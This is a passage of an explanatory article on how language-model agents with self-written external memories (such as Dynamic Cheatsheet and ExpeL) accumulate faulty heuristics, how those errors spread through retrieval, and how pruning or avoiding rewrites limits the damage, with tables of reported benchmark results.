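# How errors spread through the external memory of a language model that learns at test time, and how pruning limits them

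## What is test-time learning with an external memory?

In test-time learning, an AI system improves over a sequence of queries after its release. A large language model, a program that continues text, normally doesn't improve this way. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and these usually stay fixed after release. If someone asks the model the same hard question twice, its second attempt doesn't draw on the first, and it may well make the same mistake again.

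An external memory lets a language model learn at test time without changing its weights. After working on a query, the system saves some text, such as a formula, a piece of code or a warning about a mistake to avoid, and adds it to the prompts of later queries. Because this only requires sending text to the model and reading its output, it works with commercial models whose weights users cannot access. However, the model can write down something false, and a false entry is as easily added to later prompts as a true one. Much of the research on these memories therefore concerns how errors get in, how far they spread, and whether deleting entries limits the damage.

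Other kinds of test-time learning change the model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any method in which a deployed system updates some writable state, using its test inputs or feedback on them, and then reuses that state during the same deployment. The state may be the weights, a small module attached to the model, or a memory. The definition excludes the temporary values that a model computes while producing an ordinary answer. In the systems below, the writable state is text.

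### Text memories before 2025

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had a model retry tasks it had failed. After each failure, another model call wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, and the model read it on the next attempt. The memory usually held one to three reflections. In AlfWorld, a text game of household chores, the agent (a model that acts in steps) completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. But each reflection helped only with retries of the same task.

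*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft and carries what it learns from one task to the next. GPT-4 writes small programs for jobs such as crafting a stone shovel. When a second GPT-4 call judges that a program worked, the system adds it to a library, and for each new task it looks up the five most relevant programs. In a fresh game world, the agent needed an average of 19 rounds of prompting to make a diamond pickaxe with the library and 36 without it, with three trials in each condition.

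*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is a clear example of what such a memory can hold. Its agent practised on training tasks, then had one try at each unseen task. From the practice it kept two kinds of text, trajectories and heuristics. A trajectory is the raw record of one attempt, with its actions, observations and outcome. ExpeL stored these and fetched the most similar successful ones as worked examples. A heuristic is a strategy, rule, code snippet or piece of advice meant for reuse. ExpeL had GPT-4 compare failed attempts with successful ones and write general rules, all of which went into every prompt. GPT-4 could also edit old rules and vote them up or down. A new rule started with a count of two, and the system deleted it if the count fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues wanted this safeguard because even a successful attempt can be a poor one and lead to a bad rule.

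A trajectory lets a later reader check what the agent tried and how it turned out, but it is long and tied to one case. A heuristic is short and covers many cases, but it omits most of the detail about where it came from.

### The Dynamic Cheatsheet loop

ExpeL builds its memory during practice and uses it during the test. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, by Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), the memory grows during the test, one query at a time. The system has a generator, which answers queries, and a curator, which determines what the memory should contain. In the experiments, the same model filled both roles under different prompts.

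The cumulative version uses the following loop, where xᵢ is the i-th query, Mᵢ is the memory at that point and yᵢ is the answer.

1. The generator receives the query and the whole memory, and produces an answer: yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ).
2. The curator receives the old memory, the query and the answer, and produces a new memory: Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ).
3. The next query arrives, and the generator answers it with Mᵢ₊₁ in its prompt.

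Only M changes between queries, so it holds everything the system has learned. The curator rewrites the whole memory rather than adding new entries to the old ones. In their published curator prompt, Suzgun and colleagues warn that anything the curator doesn't copy is permanently lost. They allow roughly 2,000 to 2,500 words for the memory and ask for entries that contain a description, a worked example or some code, and a count of how often the strategy has helped.

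The curator never receives the true answers, which the researchers used to score the system, so it has to judge for itself whether yᵢ is right and whether it belongs in memory. In a review of the released code, also titled *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, the developers of Commonplace, a knowledge-base system, confirm this for the cumulative version. The program scores an answer only after the curator has rewritten the memory, and does not pass the result on. The curator does get some outside information, because the generator can write Python code and have it run, and the output becomes part of the answer that the curator reads. This output provides a real check on tasks where a program can test a solution, but may provide none for a question about chemistry.

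The second version, which Suzgun and colleagues call retrieval and synthesis, revises the memory before answering. It also keeps an archive of every past query with the answer the model gave. For a new query it performs three operations:

- Rᵢ = Retr(xᵢ, past query–answer pairs, k), which fetches the k most similar past queries with their answers, where k = 3;
- Mᵢ = Cur(Mᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, Rᵢ), in which the curator revises the memory with the new query and the fetched pairs in view;
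- yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ), in which the generator answers from the revised memory.

Suzgun and colleagues made the change because the cumulative version cannot adjust its memory to a query until it has answered it, and because it loses past answers that the curator did not write down. With the archive, the system stores trajectories, or at least the question and answer from each, alongside the heuristics in M. Nobody has marked the archived answers right or wrong, so the curator has to judge them too.

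### How retrieval finds similar queries

To compare texts by content, the system turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Suzgun and colleagues embedded the raw questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Think of each list as an arrow from the origin. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

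cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a. The cosine similarity is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. Suppose a new arithmetic puzzle has the embedding (4, 3), whose length is √(16 + 9) = 5, and the archive holds four past queries. The numbers are invented, and every arrow has length 5 to keep the division simple.

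| Past query | Embedding | Dot product with (4, 3) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar puzzle with other numbers | (3, 4) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| An equation with missing operators | (5, 0) | 20 + 0 = 20 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| A word problem about percentages | (0, 5) | 0 + 15 = 15 | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| A question about cell biology | (−3, 4) | −12 + 12 = 0 | 0/25 = 0 |

Top-k retrieval sorts the past queries by this score and takes the first k. With k = 3 the system fetches the first three rows and leaves out the biology question. Suzgun and colleagues also tried k = 5 and k = 7 and saw no significant gain.

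The percentage problem is retrieved even though it has little to do with the puzzle, because the rule selects three items and sets no minimum score. The score also compares only the questions, so a past question at 0.96 ranks first whether or not the model answered it correctly.

### The Game of 24

The most striking result comes from the Game of 24, a puzzle that gives four numbers and asks for an expression that uses each exactly once and equals 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Four numbers allow 24 orderings, 64 choices of operators and 5 ways to place the brackets, so there are at most 7,680 expressions to try. A program can check them all in a moment, but a language model that does the arithmetic in prose tries a few and often makes mistakes.

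Suzgun and colleagues ran 100 of these puzzles in sequence. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 10% of them. In the retrieval version, GPT-4o wrote a brute-force Python solver early in the run, which the curator stored. The generator reused roughly the same program from then on, and accuracy over the whole run was 99%. The cumulative version reached 93%. At the end of the retrieval run, the usage count beside the solver was 99, but the Commonplace review points out that the curator model writes these counts itself and no code tallies them.

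The improvement came mainly from a general heuristic in the memory. The generator's prompt in Dynamic Cheatsheet is also longer than the plain one and encourages the model to write and run Python, so Suzgun and colleagues tested the longer prompt with a memory that always stayed empty. GPT-4o scored 19%. They also tested retrieval without a curator, pasting similar past puzzles and the model's answers into the prompt word for word. GPT-4o then scored 6%, lower than with the plain prompt, presumably because most of the pasted answers were wrong.

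Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet went through the same loop but improved only from 12% to 14% on Game of 24. It kept doing the arithmetic by hand, so it never stored a solver in memory. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that success depends on a model's capacity to find and record reusable strategies. But their results on another task, the Math Equation Balancer, suggest that Claude had this capacity, at least for a similar task. In that task, a model has to fill in missing operators, as in 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6. Claude stored a working routine, and its score rose from 44.8% to 100% with the cumulative version. The memory lets a model reuse a good strategy once it finds one, but Claude didn't find one in its Game of 24 run.

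### How much the memory adds

The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the eight test sets. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Task and model | Plain prompt | Long prompt, empty memory | Retrieval, no curator | Cumulative version | Retrieval version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
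| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Equation Balancer, GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Equation Balancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 100 | 97.8 |
| AIME 2024, GPT-4o | 20.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o | 57.1 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
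| GPQA-Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

The headline gains are measured against the plain prompt. The empty-memory score is a fairer baseline, and several gains are smaller against it. GPT-4o doubled its score on AIME 2024, from 20% to 40%, but the longer prompt alone raised it to 36.7%, so the memory added one problem out of 30. Claude's 50% on the same exam is four problems above its empty-memory score. Its gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable, at about 17 questions out of 198.

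Two further comparisons are evidence that the curator helps. When the system appended its full history to each prompt, Claude reached 26.7% on AIME 2024, and GPT-4o fell to 13.3%, below its plain-prompt score. Taking the most common of three independent plain-prompt answers gave Claude 23.3%, no better than a single answer, so this simple use of extra computation does not explain the gain. The memory also increased Claude's average token use on AIME 2024, from 370 tokens (word fragments) with the plain prompt to 1,831 with the cumulative version.

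The gains were largest where one method solved nearly every item in the sequence. They were smaller on more varied material, and on some tasks GPT-4o scored lower with the memory than without it. Suzgun and colleagues explain both outcomes the same way: a good heuristic spreads to similar questions, and faulty ones "can be equally amplified".

Suzgun and colleagues presented a revised version in March 2026 at EACL, a conference on computational linguistics. The method, equations and main-table figures are unchanged. Two mismatches between the text and the table also remain. For GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond with the retrieval version, the text gives 58.1% and the table 57.1%. For GPT-4o with full history on AIME 2024, the text gives 6.7% and the table 13.3%. Suzgun and colleagues (2026) also state that they could not repeat every run, and they report no error bars. They cite the cost, although they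 put their total spending at about $100. They write that preliminary repeats showed consistent trends. The missing repeats and error bars matter for results like the Game of 24, where a whole run can depend on whether one useful entry appears early.

These results are also from 2025, and much stronger models have since overtaken the ones tested. A current model would probably write the brute-force solver on the first puzzle without a memory. The jump from 10% to 99% is still good evidence for how the mechanism works, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much a memory adds today.

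### Memory in deployed agents

The idea has moved from experiments into products. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code (as of 2026), describes two ways to carry knowledge from one session to the next. Users write standing instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and Claude keeps its own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory, based on the user's corrections and preferences. These notes cover things like build commands and what Claude learned while debugging.

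A user's correction is feedback from outside the model, which Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator does not receive. The notes also enter the prompt without a similarity search. According to Anthropic, the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes load at the start of every session in the same working copy of a project. The model treats the notes as context, and no program makes it follow them. A mistaken note in the loaded portion is therefore in the prompt every session, whatever the task. Niu and colleagues warn more generally that persistent memories can grow stale, contaminated or too large.

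## How do faulty heuristics get into the memory?

A faulty heuristic is a stored strategy that is wrong, or that is right only under conditions its text no longer states. It can enter the memory when the system accepts a wrong attempt as right and writes a lesson from it. It can also come from a correct attempt, if a model makes a mistake while turning that attempt into a general lesson or rewriting the lesson later. A more accurate judge of answers would help the system reject wrong attempts, but it wouldn't prevent mistakes in writing or rewriting lessons.

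### Wrong attempts accepted as right

Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered accuracy on some tasks. On 250 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a professional-level multiple-choice exam, GPT-4o scored 53.2% with the plain prompt and 44.0% with the cumulative version, or 23 fewer correct answers. The longer prompt explains little of this drop, since GPT-4o scored 51.6% with that prompt and an empty memory. On 250 physics questions, the score fell from 75.6% to 70.4%, but the longer prompt alone lowered it to 70.8%. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on AIME 2024 with the retrieval version, a difference of one problem out of 30, which is too small to mean much by itself.

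Suzgun and colleagues explain the small model's results by the quality of what it stores. A small model solves few hard problems, so its memory fills with wrong or partial attempts. It is also worse at finding the useful entries in a long prompt and applying them properly. For GPT-4o they suggest, more tentatively, that gaps in its subject knowledge made the memory less reliable. They inferred both explanations from the scores and publish no count of wrong entries.

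With the same curator, a weak model would fill a larger share of its memory with wrong answers than a strong one. Suppose the curator stores 80% of the right answers it receives and 20% of the wrong ones (the numbers are invented). If the model solves 20 problems out of 30, the curator stores 16 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so 11% of the memory is wrong. If the model solves only 5, the curator stores 4 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so more than half of the memory is wrong. The real gap is probably wider, because in Dynamic Cheatsheet the weak model is also the curator.

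Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of feedback more directly in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They ran the cumulative version of Dynamic Cheatsheet with DeepSeek-V3.1 on two financial tests, with and without the true answers available during memory updates. In FiNER, the model chooses from 139 labels for items in financial reports, and in Formula, it does calculations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

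| Test | No memory | Memory, with true answers | Memory, without true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER | 70.7 | 74.2 | 68.3 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 69.5 | 62.5 |

Dynamic Cheatsheet improved results when it had reliable feedback but made them worse otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and email apps, it raised the average score from 42.4% to 51.9% without access to the correct answers. The agent's code runs against the apps, and the curator can use the resulting errors as feedback.

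A lesson can be wrong even when the run it came from was correctly judged a success or failure. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this label covers a whole trajectory and doesn't show which of its many actions mattered, so whoever writes the lesson has to guess. In one of the paper's examples, ExpeL stored the rule that a lamp task in AlfWorld ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The run the rule came from contradicts it, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task it could solve without memory.

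Lee and colleagues looked for the causes of 355 such failures across five memory methods, all on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and judged where they parted. It traced 184 failures, or 52%, to a stored entry that the agent had followed:

- 70 entries were wrong.
- 41 were valid but did not fit the task.
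- 45 were valid but the agent misused them.
- In 28 cases the agent followed one entry when the memory held a better one.

The other 171 failures showed no link to the memory, partly because agents vary from run to run and partly because a cause often leaves no trace in the text.

Failed attempts can also produce false rules even when the curator is shown that they failed. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a series of grid puzzles and showed it past attempts, with the wrong output beside each failed one. They expected it to use the failures to remove bad entries, but it treated a recurring fragment of the failed code as a deliberate technique. It then wrote a rule about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, which applied to none of the puzzles. At the end of the run, two of the five entries in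 the memory were versions of this rule.

### Text lost in rewriting

Consolidation rewrites several trajectories or entries into a shorter, more general lesson. Its simplest failure is losing text. Suzgun and colleagues found that Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator sometimes wrote a line such as "Previous content … preserved" instead of copying the old entries, which then disappeared from the memory.

When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, the memory contained 18,282 tokens at step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the curator rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no memory. They called this "context collapse". Their own method avoids full rewrites by adding and updating separate items.

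This was a single case study, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (a different group) saw a similar event in AlfWorld. At one step of a long run, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries totaling 48,506 characters into one entry of 1,960 characters. The new entry was a ten-step procedure meant to cover every type of chore. Three sizes of the model Qwen3.5 then used the memory on 48 test games. Compared with using the memory from one step earlier, the smallest won 6 fewer games, the middle one 10 fewer, and the largest 13 fewer. All three still did better than with no memory.

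A collapse like this is easy to notice because the memory suddenly shrinks. The rest of the work by Zhang, Lin and colleagues is about memories that stay a normal size while their content gets worse.

### Faulty memories from correct solutions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues wanted to rule out bad attempts as the cause, so they built memories from material they knew to be good. Their main tests use puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows ten pairs of grids, and the model must write a Python function that turns every input into its output. A generator creates the puzzles by combining one of six rules for selecting shapes, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, with one of seven operations, such as recolouring or mirroring. The researchers therefore have a correct program for every puzzle and know which puzzles belong together.

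For the central experiment they took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They compared two ways of building a memory from the correct programs:

- In streamed updates, GPT-5.4 received one puzzle at a time with its correct program and revised the memory after each one. It went through the set ten times.
- In whole-pool updates, it received all 19 puzzles and programs together and wrote the memory from the full set.

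GPT-5.4 then attempted the same 19 puzzles with the finished memory in its prompt. It solved 18 with the whole-pool memory and 10 (52.6%) with the streamed memory, although it had been given a correct solution to each puzzle ten times.

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.4 failed 54% of the puzzles, but according to the main text, it solved 54% and failed 46%. The plotted accuracy of 52.6% and the count of 10 solved out of 19 imply a failure rate of 47%, so the abstract seems to have swapped failures and successes.

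Starting at 100% also makes the fall look larger than it is. The researchers picked these puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it on the next try. Lee and colleagues measured this effect with another model and other tasks. When they reran their agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in most earlier runs.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues addressed most of this problem by repeating the experiment on a larger scale. They ran it ten times on the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory.

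| Memory | Average success rate | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The average fell by 20 points, and the standard deviation between runs was about 5. The last column is stronger evidence. Its first entry results from how the researchers chose the puzzles, but the others are hard to explain by luck. If the model solves a puzzle half the time, it has about one chance in a thousand of failing on it ten times in a row, and after ten rounds it had done so on 13 puzzles.

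After one round, GPT-5.4 solved about 18 of the 33 puzzles per run (55.1%), all from the same 22, so its success rate on those 22 was about 83%. The memory had made the model much more reliable on these puzzles but unable to solve the other 11. After nine more rounds, its success rate on the puzzles it could still solve had dropped to about 64%, and most of the early benefit was gone.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also repeated the comparison between the two kinds of update ten times on the original 19 puzzles, averaging 70.0% with whole-pool updates and 55.8% with streamed ones. Even the whole-pool average is far below the first run's 18 out of 19. Ordinary variation between attempts and the memory itself may each explain some of that drop, but the two are hard to separate because the researchers don't report a no-memory score for these ten runs.

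There are several possible reasons why streaming does more damage. A curator that sees one puzzle at a time has little evidence about which features are general. Its early mistakes stay in the memory and influence the next rewrite, and each rewrite can lose more detail. In an ablation, which removes parts of the procedure one at a time, editing entries in place did harm, while deleting them helped.

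### How general the decline is

Similar declines appeared in other environments. In WebShop, a simulated online store, Zhang, Lin and colleagues used Agent Workflow Memory, a method that turns successful trajectories into reusable procedures. The agent succeeded 64% of the time with a memory built from 8 trajectories but 20% of the time with one built from 128, the same as with no memory. In ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then fell. In AlfWorld, streamed memories scored 17 to 38 points lower than memories built from the whole pool.

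In one AlfWorld run, GPT-5.4 created the starting memory by condensing 768 successful trajectories into ten entries. With this memory, the largest Qwen3.5 model won 41 of 48 games, compared with 19 without memory. GPT-5-nano then revised the memory 200 times, each time using six new summaries of successful games. With the final version, the same Qwen3.5 model won 22 games. This shows that later revisions can make a good starting memory worse, although the model that revised this one was much weaker than the model that wrote it.

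The decline is less clear on puzzles that the curator has not seen. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% of new grid puzzles. When it had to update the memory after every training puzzle, it scored 51.8% after 100 updates, 41.0% after 200 and 43.2% after 400, so the memory lost much of its value but still helped a little. When the curator received 32 puzzles at a time, the scores after 100, 200 and 400 puzzles were 56.2%, 50.4% and 59.0%, with no lasting decline. With the original solved examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 did much better than with either memory, scoring up to 76.6%.

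Zhang, Lin and colleagues also checked whether long prompts could explain the losses, since models sometimes do worse when a prompt contains a lot of irrelevant text. They padded the prompt with unrelated puzzles. Increasing the padding from about 99,000 tokens to about 790,000 lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 3.6 points and GPT-5.5's by only 2.2. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the first 99,000 tokens, but the rewritten memories shown in the paper are far shorter than that.

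Another test suggests that part of the problem is how heavily the model relies on the memory. The researchers used a program called GEPA to search for a better prompt to use with an already degraded memory, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt told the model to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with the examples.

### Grouping unlike tasks

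Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe three mechanisms behind faulty memories. One is that the curator merges tasks that need different methods. After GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles from all six families ten times, its memory contained a single entry. The entry was a correct method for one kind of puzzle, which is to treat the largest shape as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out the shapes inside.

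The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle that required erasing every shape of one colour. Without memory, it wrote a short program that solved all ten test grids. With the memory, it looked for a frame, erased everything else and returned an empty grid, failing all ten. The entry would have been harmless if its text had limited it to puzzles with frames.

In another run, GPT-5.4's memory held two entries after 250 puzzles, both about keeping the most common shape. On a puzzle that required keeping the largest shape, the program it wrote with this memory differed from the one it wrote without memory only in the test for which shapes to keep. That change cut its score from ten grids to two.

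GPT-5.4 can tell the six families apart. When it could choose what to store and kept the original puzzles, its collection eventually covered all six, though this took 71 steps and 568 puzzles. When it had to write a general lesson from every batch of eight, it regularly merged families before it had seen enough puzzles to separate them. This is consistent with the better results from batches of 32.

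### Losing a lesson's conditions of use

Rewriting can also remove the part of a lesson that limits when it applies. In one of AlfWorld's six task types, the player must examine an object under a desk lamp. Over the course of 200 rewrites by GPT-5-nano, this turned into an instruction to always light up targets with the desk lamp while planning and fetching. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries contained a version of that instruction, although only 8 of the 48 test games involved a lamp. Useful advice had also disappeared, such as the tip that a player can cool an object with the fridge without putting it inside.

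ExpeL's voting system did not prevent this kind of drift. Zhang, Lin and colleagues followed ExpeL's top-rated rule through 200 updates in AlfWorld. It began with 28 votes as specific advice on how to examine one object with another. By update 80 it had 46 votes and had become a general remark about choosing simple actions. By update 200 it had 99 votes and had become advice to prefer actions that advance the current goal, which applies to any task. Each edit added to the count instead of resetting it, so the final rule kept the votes of the better rules it had replaced.

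The clearest evidence that a single bad entry can do harm comes from an experiment on WebShop. The researchers built a memory of eight procedures from 128 perfect trajectories. The eighth procedure was to go to the next page of results if nothing on the current page matched, and to continue until a suitable item appeared. It included no definition of a suitable item and no rule for when to stop. The researchers deleted only this entry and reran the 50 shopping tasks.

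| Agent | Memory | Perfect purchases | Clicks to turn the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | All eight procedures | 7 of 50 | 421 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Without the eighth | 14 of 50 | 181 |
| GPT-5-mini | All eight procedures | 18 of 50 | 559 |
| GPT-5-mini | Without the eighth | 23 of 50 | 246 |

These are single runs, so a difference of five or seven tasks could be partly chance. But page-turning fell by more than half for both models, as we would expect if the entry had been causing it.

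Other work has found the same loss of restrictions in different kinds of memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which consolidation kept a claim but dropped its source's restrictions on it in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. It also cites a test in which programs that shorten an agent's working context kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

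*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from conversational memory in which a user mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. A careless system may store this as the general fact that ibuprofen works for headaches and leave out that it can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. Ha and colleagues also studied cases where a system answered a question without enough evidence from the conversation, and they traced 97.7% of these errors to when the system wrote the memory.

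Mixing tasks makes such losses more common. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, in which it either wrote a new memory for each task or kept updating one shared memory. According to a language model that labelled the entries, the shared memory collected overgeneralised entries about five times as fast and useless ones about 20 times as fast. GPT-5.4-mini's total score was 203 points lower with the shared memory.

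### Overfitting to a narrow stream

A stream of nearly identical tasks can produce lessons that depend on irrelevant details. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeatedly gave the curator puzzles from one family, accuracy stayed stable on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations from the same family.

One AlfWorld entry is an instruction to turn on the desk lamp once the vase is on the desk, then finish by taking the vase from the desk. This advice is useless for a game about a CD on a shelf. However, the entry came from a mixed stream, so it shows that lessons can be too specific, but not that a narrow stream causes this.

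There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the other two. The evidence comes mainly from one plotted result, and the paper's most detailed example of a narrow stream suggests the opposite. In that example, GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times from a single puzzle about recolouring the largest shape, and the repetition made the lesson vaguer. The first version mentioned maximum size, while the last mentioned only the maximum of an unspecified numeric attribute.

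### Do stronger models escape this?

Many of these experiments forced the model to rewrite its memory at fixed moments, often with a small model as curator. To test whether a capable agent would do better on its own, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave four models full control over their memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. Each model ran at maximum reasoning effort and could inspect, revise and delete entries freely. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on 50 grid puzzles.

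| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved at first and then declined. The strongest, GPT-5.5, gained one puzzle at its peak and ended five puzzles below its score without memory. Its strength did not prevent the decline, although it also had the least room to improve.

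The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because a peak is the best of several noisy scores, so scores would probably fall from it even if the memory's quality hadn't changed. Comparing the last column with the first avoids this problem. By that measure, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each lost five puzzles, GLM 5.2 solved the same number, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained four. Zhang, Lin and colleagues write that every model fell to or below its no-memory level, but Claude Sonnet 5 did not. They report no repeat runs for this table, and stronger models have come out since.

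The same caution applies to their survey of seven published memory systems, including Dynamic Cheatsheet. Each system declined from its peak in at least one setting. On AppWorld, Dynamic Cheatsheet lost 20 points from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 14 with Claude Sonnet 5. Because all seven declined, the pattern is unlikely to come from one badly built system, but the size of each decline is probably overstated.

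### Later studies

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment with the 19 puzzles. The closest thing to a replication is *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026), which tests how much a self-written memory varies when the procedure stays the same. It mainly studies the method of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, which stores lessons as separate items. The researchers built three memories in each of eleven settings and counted a memory as harmful if the model scored more than 5 points lower with it than with no memory. Retesting the same memory never changed the score by more than 5 points.

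The same procedure produced both helpful and harmful memories. In one setting all three were harmful, and one of them lowered performance by 69.6 points. Dynamic Cheatsheet also varied between runs with a small model on WebShop, where one run scored 13.2 points higher than with no memory and another scored 14.0 lower. These results support the finding that a self-written memory can do serious damage. They also weaken any conclusion drawn from a gain or loss in a single run, including many of the results from Suzgun and colleagues and from Zhang, Lin and colleagues.

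A single bad write can do measurable harm. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that deleting one WebShop procedure raised the number of successes for both agents, and that a single merge in AlfWorld reduced successes by up to 13 out of 48 games. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, interprets the decline too broadly when it cites their work for the view that harm depends on how much a system has written and not on any single bad write.

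Consolidation also worked in some cases. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows a lesson about the desk lamp in AlfWorld, the same subject that went wrong under GPT-5-nano. In this run the lesson began as a specific action, gained support from games with different objects, and survived as a general rule while incidental details faded. After later successes, the system also corrected its memory by attributing early failed searches for an apple and a potato to the effort of searching. This example comes from one run, so it doesn't show how often consolidation succeeds.

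A curator's errors seem to depend at least partly on its training. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) describes a system that checks each memory update for missing information, damage to existing entries and unsupported additions, and trains the model to prefer updates without these faults. Compared with the best rival on each measure, the system reduced omissions by 40.1%, damage by 79.1% and unsupported additions by 50.0%.

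Avoiding rewrites is simpler. Lee and colleagues tested a memory in which a model wrote up to three lessons from each past run and never changed them. Across eight sets of agent tasks, the average score rose from 79.5% without memory to 87.0%. ExpeL, which edits its rules, reached 80.3% with the same model and the same past runs. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to editing alone. The lessons helped on average even though they came from the agent's own successes and failures, with no correct solutions to learn from.

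## How does one stored error spread to later answers?

A stored error spreads when the system retrieves it for a similar query, the model follows it, and the system stores the new wrong answer as well. Suppose an agent answers questions about hospital records by writing code, and reads its four most similar past attempts before each question. (The example is invented.)

1. A question asks how many patients received a certain drug. The agent's code counts prescriptions instead of patients, so anyone with three prescriptions counts three times. The system stores the question with this code.
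2. A later question asks the same about another drug. It differs from the stored question by one word, so the faulty attempt ranks first in the search.
3. The model changes the name of the drug in the code and keeps the counting mistake.
4. The system stores this attempt too. After two more questions of this kind, all four examples in the prompt can contain the mistake.

How far a stored error spreads depends on how closely the model follows what it reads, how many similar queries arrive, and which attempts the system saves to memory.

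### Experience-following

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) measures how closely three agents follow their own past attempts. Each agent stores past queries with the outputs it produced, and reads the pairs most similar to a new query as worked examples. The agents store only these trajectories and no general heuristics. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

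| | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write code to answer clinicians' questions about health records | Plan the path of a car | Name the type of attack from features of network traffic |
| Test queries | 2,392 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Records at the start | 100 | 180 | 100 |
| Records retrieved per query | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Measure of success | Correct answer | Average distance from the true path below 2.5 over three seconds | Correct attack type |

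For every query, the researchers compared the new input with the retrieved inputs, and the new output with a retrieved output. The measures differ because the agents handle different kinds of data:

- For health records, input similarity is the highest cosine similarity between the new question and the retrieved ones. Output similarity comes from a program that detects plagiarism in code.
- For driving, the inputs are lists of numbers that describe the car's state, its goal and its recent path. Their similarity is 1 when two lists are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Output similarity is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two planned paths, so paths at a distance of 0.5 score 0.78 and paths at a distance of 2 score 0.02.
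- For network traffic, the researchers averaged the relative difference across all features. Rates of 80 and 100 packets, for instance, differ by 0.2. Output similarity is the similarity between the embeddings of the two answers.

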